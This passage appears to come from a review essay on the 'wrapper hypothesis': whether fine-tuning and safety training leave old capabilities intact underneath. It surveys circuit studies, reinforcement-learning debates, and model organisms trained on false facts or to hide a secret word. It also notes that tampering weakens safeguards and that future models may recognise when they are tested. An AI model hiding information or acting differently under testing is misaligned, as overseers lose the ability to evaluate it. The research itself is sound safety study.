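Barez and colleagues also say that the wrapper observation motivated efforts to filter pretraining data, with *Deep Ignorance* as their main example. The epigraph suggests the same. None of the survey's authors worked on the joint studies. However, Stella Biderman, one of its senior advisers, had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, so the survey is probably a good guide to that project's motives. It also describes a follow-up by Rathi and Radford, who filtered individual tokens instead of removing whole documents as O'Brien's team had. Token filtering did less damage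 to the abilities they wanted to keep and became more effective as models grew, over a hundredfold range of scale.

### Comparing mechanisms

The survey makes more technical use of *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* in a passage on how to study models during training. Researchers can restart training several times from one saved checkpoint, change a single factor such as the order of the data, and compare the resulting models. If the loss stays low along the straight line between two models' weights, researchers usually infer that training had already settled on a solution before the runs split.

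Drawing on the work of Lubana's team, Barez and colleagues conjecture that a barrier on that path suggests the two models rely on different mechanisms. This could help someone who has explained how a model works at one checkpoint judge whether the explanation is likely to hold at another. They add that two models with no barrier between them may still work differently. Their paraphrase is the closest to the original of those considered here.

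The same survey has a section on model diffing, which compares the internals of two models, often the same model before and after fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues asked a similar question, but the section cites neither of their papers. Much of the work it covers uses sparse autoencoders to look for features that only the fine-tuned model has. Barez and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a feature, and that current methods cannot tell a rotated feature from a new one. They advise treating apparently new features as hypotheses.

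Synthetic tasks could help here by letting researchers check whether a diffing tool wrongly flagged an old capability as new. Menon, Shrivastava, Lubana and Krueger have already used formal languages to test sparse autoencoders, though not for this purpose.

O'Brien and colleagues want interpretability researchers to find out what "deep" and "shallow" ignorance look like inside a language model. They name the fine-tuning study as one of the few to have examined this, and they have released their filtered and unfiltered models to support such research. Pruning and probing those models would test the part of the wrapper hypothesis that their own fine-tuning experiments could not test.

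## The dispute over whether the findings hold for frontier models

Few researchers have criticised the joint studies by name. Most objections are to research on toy models in general, which uses deliberately simplified networks or datasets. The clearest challenges to Jain and colleagues' work are short passages in which other teams explain why they ran their own experiments.

Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* that the fine-tuning study's main finding "resonates" with theirs. But they contrasted its compiled networks with the established language models they had used, which they thought better represented real language tasks. This contrast is a little unfair, since Jain and colleagues also trained networks in the ordinary way, and the 2023 workshop version of their study, *How Does Fine-Tuning Affect Your Model?*, already included the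 TinyStories models.

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) listed the fine-tuning study among works that often examine tasks the pretrained model already does well, or that fine-tune on general data. They wrote that such findings may not apply when a model starts out poor at a task and needs training on specialised data.

Jain and colleagues would probably accept some of this criticism. When they presented their second study, they described the controlled setting as a way to "generate plausible hypotheses". So the critics disagree more with people who cite the result as a general law than with Jain and colleagues.

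### Peas, mice and toy models

A researcher who chooses both the task and the network can pick ones that suit her method, so she learns little from its success about how it would do on a problem she didn't choose. Some critics within interpretability think that toy problems, hand-picked tasks and methods that never scaled have made the whole field less productive. They would rather researchers worked on capable models and on tasks where success is useful in itself. Some of them accept artificial set-ups for testing a specific effect, but doubt that exploring them freely will turn up facts about real models.

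That last distinction is fairly favourable to the joint work, which was designed to answer a specific question. One objection to preferring real models is that future systems may differ from today's in ways that matter for safety, for instance by recognising when someone is testing them. A problem in a current chatbot is then also a stand-in for the problems of future systems, and an artificial set-up with the right property could be a better one.

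Defenders of research on small systems often compare it to biology. Mendel worked on peas because he could isolate their traits, cross the plants and count the results. Cancer researchers work on mice because they can intervene in ways they can't with patients. Small networks allow the same kind of control, and Jain and colleagues used it when they varied how often a network counted b's in pretraining. But many treatments that work in mice fail in people, so medicine tests them in clinical trials.

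In *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, Ziming Liu (2026) answers the sharper complaint that even when a toy result holds in a real model, it may hold "for entirely different reasons". Liu trained as a physicist and has his own "Physics of AI" programme, separate from Tanaka's.

Liu's remedy, which he calls interpolation, is to build a path from the toy model to the real one by changing one feature at a time, making either the network or the data a little more complex. If the behaviour changes at some step, researchers know which feature matters. One of his students had reproduced an odd behaviour of an image generator using a tiny network and two-dimensional data, but could not tell whether the cause was the same in both. Liu advised the student to keep a full-sized network and cut the data to ten images, one per class.

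By this standard, the joint studies changed a great deal at each step. Between the letter-counting and TinyStories experiments, Jain and colleagues changed the network's size, the kind of data and the behaviour they were trying to remove. Between the synthetic refusal networks and Llama, they changed nearly everything and dropped several of the tests. If the wrapper account turned out to be wrong for a large model, it would be unclear which change was responsible. The studies skipped an obvious intermediate experiment, teaching a Llama model the letter-counting shortcut and repeating the pruning there.

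### Low learning rates and long reinforcement learning

Jain and colleagues limited their findings to fine-tuning at low learning rates, but developers now also use long runs of reinforcement learning after pretraining. In these runs, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches a model anything new.

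Researchers usually measure the effect of reinforcement learning with pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If training only makes good answers more frequent, the trained model should do better on a single attempt, and the base model should catch up as *k* grows. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) argues that this happens. It reports that the base model could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning, and that the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed as training went on. Distillation, in which a model trains on the output of a stronger one, did add new patterns of reasoning.

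This resembles the wrapper hypothesis but defines capability differently. Jain and colleagues required only that the right answer be readable somewhere inside the network, whereas Yue and colleagues require it to appear in a large enough sample of the model's output. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts passes the sampling test, although no user would call it capable. Yue and colleagues also studied the training methods of early 2025, so their results can't show the limits of later methods.

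Other researchers dispute the conclusion in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a possible reconciliation. In its experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 above the base model's level only when pretraining had not covered the task heavily and the practice problems were at the model's "edge of competence", neither too easy nor too hard. Studies that found no gain had tested mathematics and coding, which pretraining covers well, while those that found large gains had used synthetic tasks that it hardly covers.

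The reconciliation is plausible, but it also comes from a controlled setting, so it faces the same doubts about transfer. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) uses such a setting for much the same reason as Jain and colleagues did. Researchers usually can't tell whether a pretrained model already had the behaviour in question. The team pretrained a transformer from scratch on simple rewriting steps and then gave it a goal to reach, so they could classify every route it took.

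All of this concerns what training adds, but the warning about safety wrappers is about what training leaves in place. A long run of reinforcement learning could add new skills without removing an unwanted old one. It could also damage existing skills. In the compiled networks, the original computation did not survive the highest learning rates, so how far the weights move may matter more than which training method is used.

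A direct test would use two versions of a large model, from before and after long reinforcement learning that penalised some ability. Researchers would reverse fine-tune the later version and compare it with a control model that never had the ability. *Deep Ignorance* supplied that kind of control for circuit breaking.

### When the base model lacks the skill

Prakash and colleagues studied a skill the base model already partly had. They gave Llama-7B short texts placing seven objects in seven boxes, such as an apple in box F, and asked it to complete a sentence like "Box F contains the". The model was right 66% of the time, against 14% for guessing. A version fine-tuned on user conversations scored 67%. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic scored 82%, although their training had nothing to do with boxes.

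The researchers then looked for the circuit, the set of components that solves the puzzles. They focused on attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. They swapped in activations from scrambled puzzles, noted which swaps reduced performance most, and narrowed the circuit to 72 heads in four groups. When they kept only those heads and replaced the output of all the remaining heads with its average, the base model still scored 66%. The two arithmetic models scored 73% and 72% with the same 72 heads. With random sets of the same number of heads, the models scored almost zero.

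The heads also seemed to have the same functions in every model. Some located the right object, others passed on its position, and a last group retrieved its name. When Prakash and colleagues copied the output of the retrieving heads from an arithmetic model into Llama-7B, the base model did as well as the arithmetic model.

Fine-tuning also added to the circuit. A separate search of the arithmetic models found circuits of 175 heads, which roughly contained the original 72. The extra heads appeared to do the same jobs as the old ones, so "enhances" seems a fair word for the title. But the team examined only one task and three fine-tuned models, and wrote that they would need more of both to know whether the pattern is typical. The arithmetic training also did nothing to discourage entity tracking, so the skill's survival supports the wrapper hypothesis less strongly than it would if the training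 had been designed to suppress it.

Wang and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which their base models did badly. Fine-tuning all the weights raised accuracy from 18.3% to 79.2% on adding and subtracting numbers up to 300, and from 15.7% to 91.5% on continuing number sequences. They treated each model as a graph, with components such as attention heads as nodes and the connections between them as edges. They estimated how much each edge affected the answer, kept the top 5%, and compared the resulting circuits at successive points in training.

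Most of the nodes stayed the same. On the three tasks Wang and colleagues compared, the edges changed two to three times as fast as the nodes, with additions and deletions concentrated in the middle layers. They concluded that fine-tuning forms new circuits largely by changing connections, not just by adding components to an old circuit.

The team also used the finding to adjust LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. They gave larger matrices to the five layers where the most edges had changed. Accuracy on the addition and subtraction task reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they picked five layers at random. This is decent evidence that the changed edges matter, but not that they amount to a new mechanism.

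The circuits from before fine-tuning are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if it reproduces the whole model's behavior, and a model with 18% accuracy mostly gives wrong answers. Its faithful circuit may be little more than the mechanism that produces those wrong answers, and learning arithmetic would probably change that mechanism a great deal.

The two studies conflict less than their summaries suggest. Both found that fine-tuned models mostly keep using the components they had. Prakash and colleagues compared sets of heads and what those heads did, whereas Wang and colleagues counted individual connections, on tasks where there was much more to learn. Jain and colleagues had also limited their finding to cases where the network already has a relevant capability, which it then learns to use in a slightly transformed version. A model that can hardly add may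 have no such capability.

That leaves the wrapper account incomplete as a theory of fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning deletes existing abilities. Wang and colleagues measured how well their models learned arithmetic and how the circuits for it changed. To test for deletion, researchers could remove the new edges from the same models and see whether the original behaviour returned, then use probes and relearning to check whether unrelated abilities had survived. If large gains in a new skill regularly destroyed old ones, that would seriously weaken the case for wrappers.

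### Narrow training as a stand-in for broad training

The letter-counting networks learned one narrow task at a time. A commercial chatbot learns to refuse harmful requests as part of much broader training that also covers conversation, instructions and code. If narrow training changes a network differently than broad training does, the small, localized wrappers might be partly due to the narrow training.

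Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) give some reason to worry about this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They examined 33 "model organisms", which are models trained to have a known odd property so that researchers can study it. Twenty had been trained on false facts, for example about baking cakes. Six had been trained on bad advice, which made them misbehave more widely. Six had been trained to hide a secret word in a game, and one had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

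The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the odd property. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations across the texts. When they added a scaled-up copy of this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model produced text much like its fine-tuning data. They then gave the results to an AI agent that could also send five prompts to the models, and it identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent that could send 50 prompts but had no access to the activation results identified it in 39%.

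Broad, chat-style fine-tuning left few or no such traces. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from a form of overfitting. When every training example shares a theme, a network can reduce its loss by representing that theme all the time, whatever text it is processing. In line with this, removing the difference made the models worse on their fine-tuning data, while two of the three models improved on ordinary text.

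The traces shrank sharply when the team mixed ordinary pretraining text into the false-fact data, even at one pretraining sample for every ten false-fact samples. With equal amounts, the agents no longer identified the subject reliably. The mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without the model organism losing its intended property.

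They do not apply the warning to the wrapper studies. They cite Jain and colleagues for the view that fine-tuning mainly modulates existing capabilities, without mentioning that the evidence came largely from narrow fine-tuning of small networks. Their own results do not directly address whether old capabilities survive, but they do raise a doubt about how compact the change is. Jain and colleagues could restore a network's ability to count a's by deleting a few neurons, but every string in that fine-tuning contained the same pattern. Broad safety training may spread its effects over far more of the network.

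This would take little work to check. Someone could repeat the letter-counting experiments with increasing amounts of pretraining data mixed into the fine-tuning set, and count how many neurons they had to delete each time. If the number stayed small, the narrowness of the fine-tuning data would not explain the wrapper.

### The size of the models

None of the models in these experiments was a frontier model when the researchers tested it. The largest one differs a good deal from claim to claim:

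| Claim | Largest model tested (parameters) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning at a low learning rate leaves old capabilities under a wrapper | 91 million | Jain and colleagues |
| Safe and unsafe prompts form separate clusters in safety-trained models | 8 billion | Jain and colleagues |
| Suppressed knowledge returns faster than models learn new knowledge | 6.9 billion | O'Brien and colleagues |
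| The same entity-tracking circuit operates before and after fine-tuning | 7 billion | Prakash and colleagues |
| Learning a new skill changes edges more than nodes | 6.7 billion | Wang and colleagues |
| Narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces | 32 billion | Minder and colleagues |
| Mixing in pretraining data largely removes the traces | 1.7 billion | Minder and colleagues |
| Tampering weakens safeguards | 70 billion | Hossain and colleagues |

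The tampering result extends to larger models than the other findings do, probably because it is the easiest to test. A researcher needs only the weights, some training data and a way to score the output. But the result concerns only behaviour, and the direct evidence about where a wrapper is located and what happens when someone deletes it comes from networks thousands of times smaller.

Pruning a large model for this purpose would be difficult even for its developer. Finding which neurons to delete requires knowing the right answers to the old task, and harmful requests rarely come with known right answers. Multiple-choice tests such as WMDP could provide them for factual knowledge, but a developer would still have to run the search, since outsiders can't delete neurons without the model's weights.
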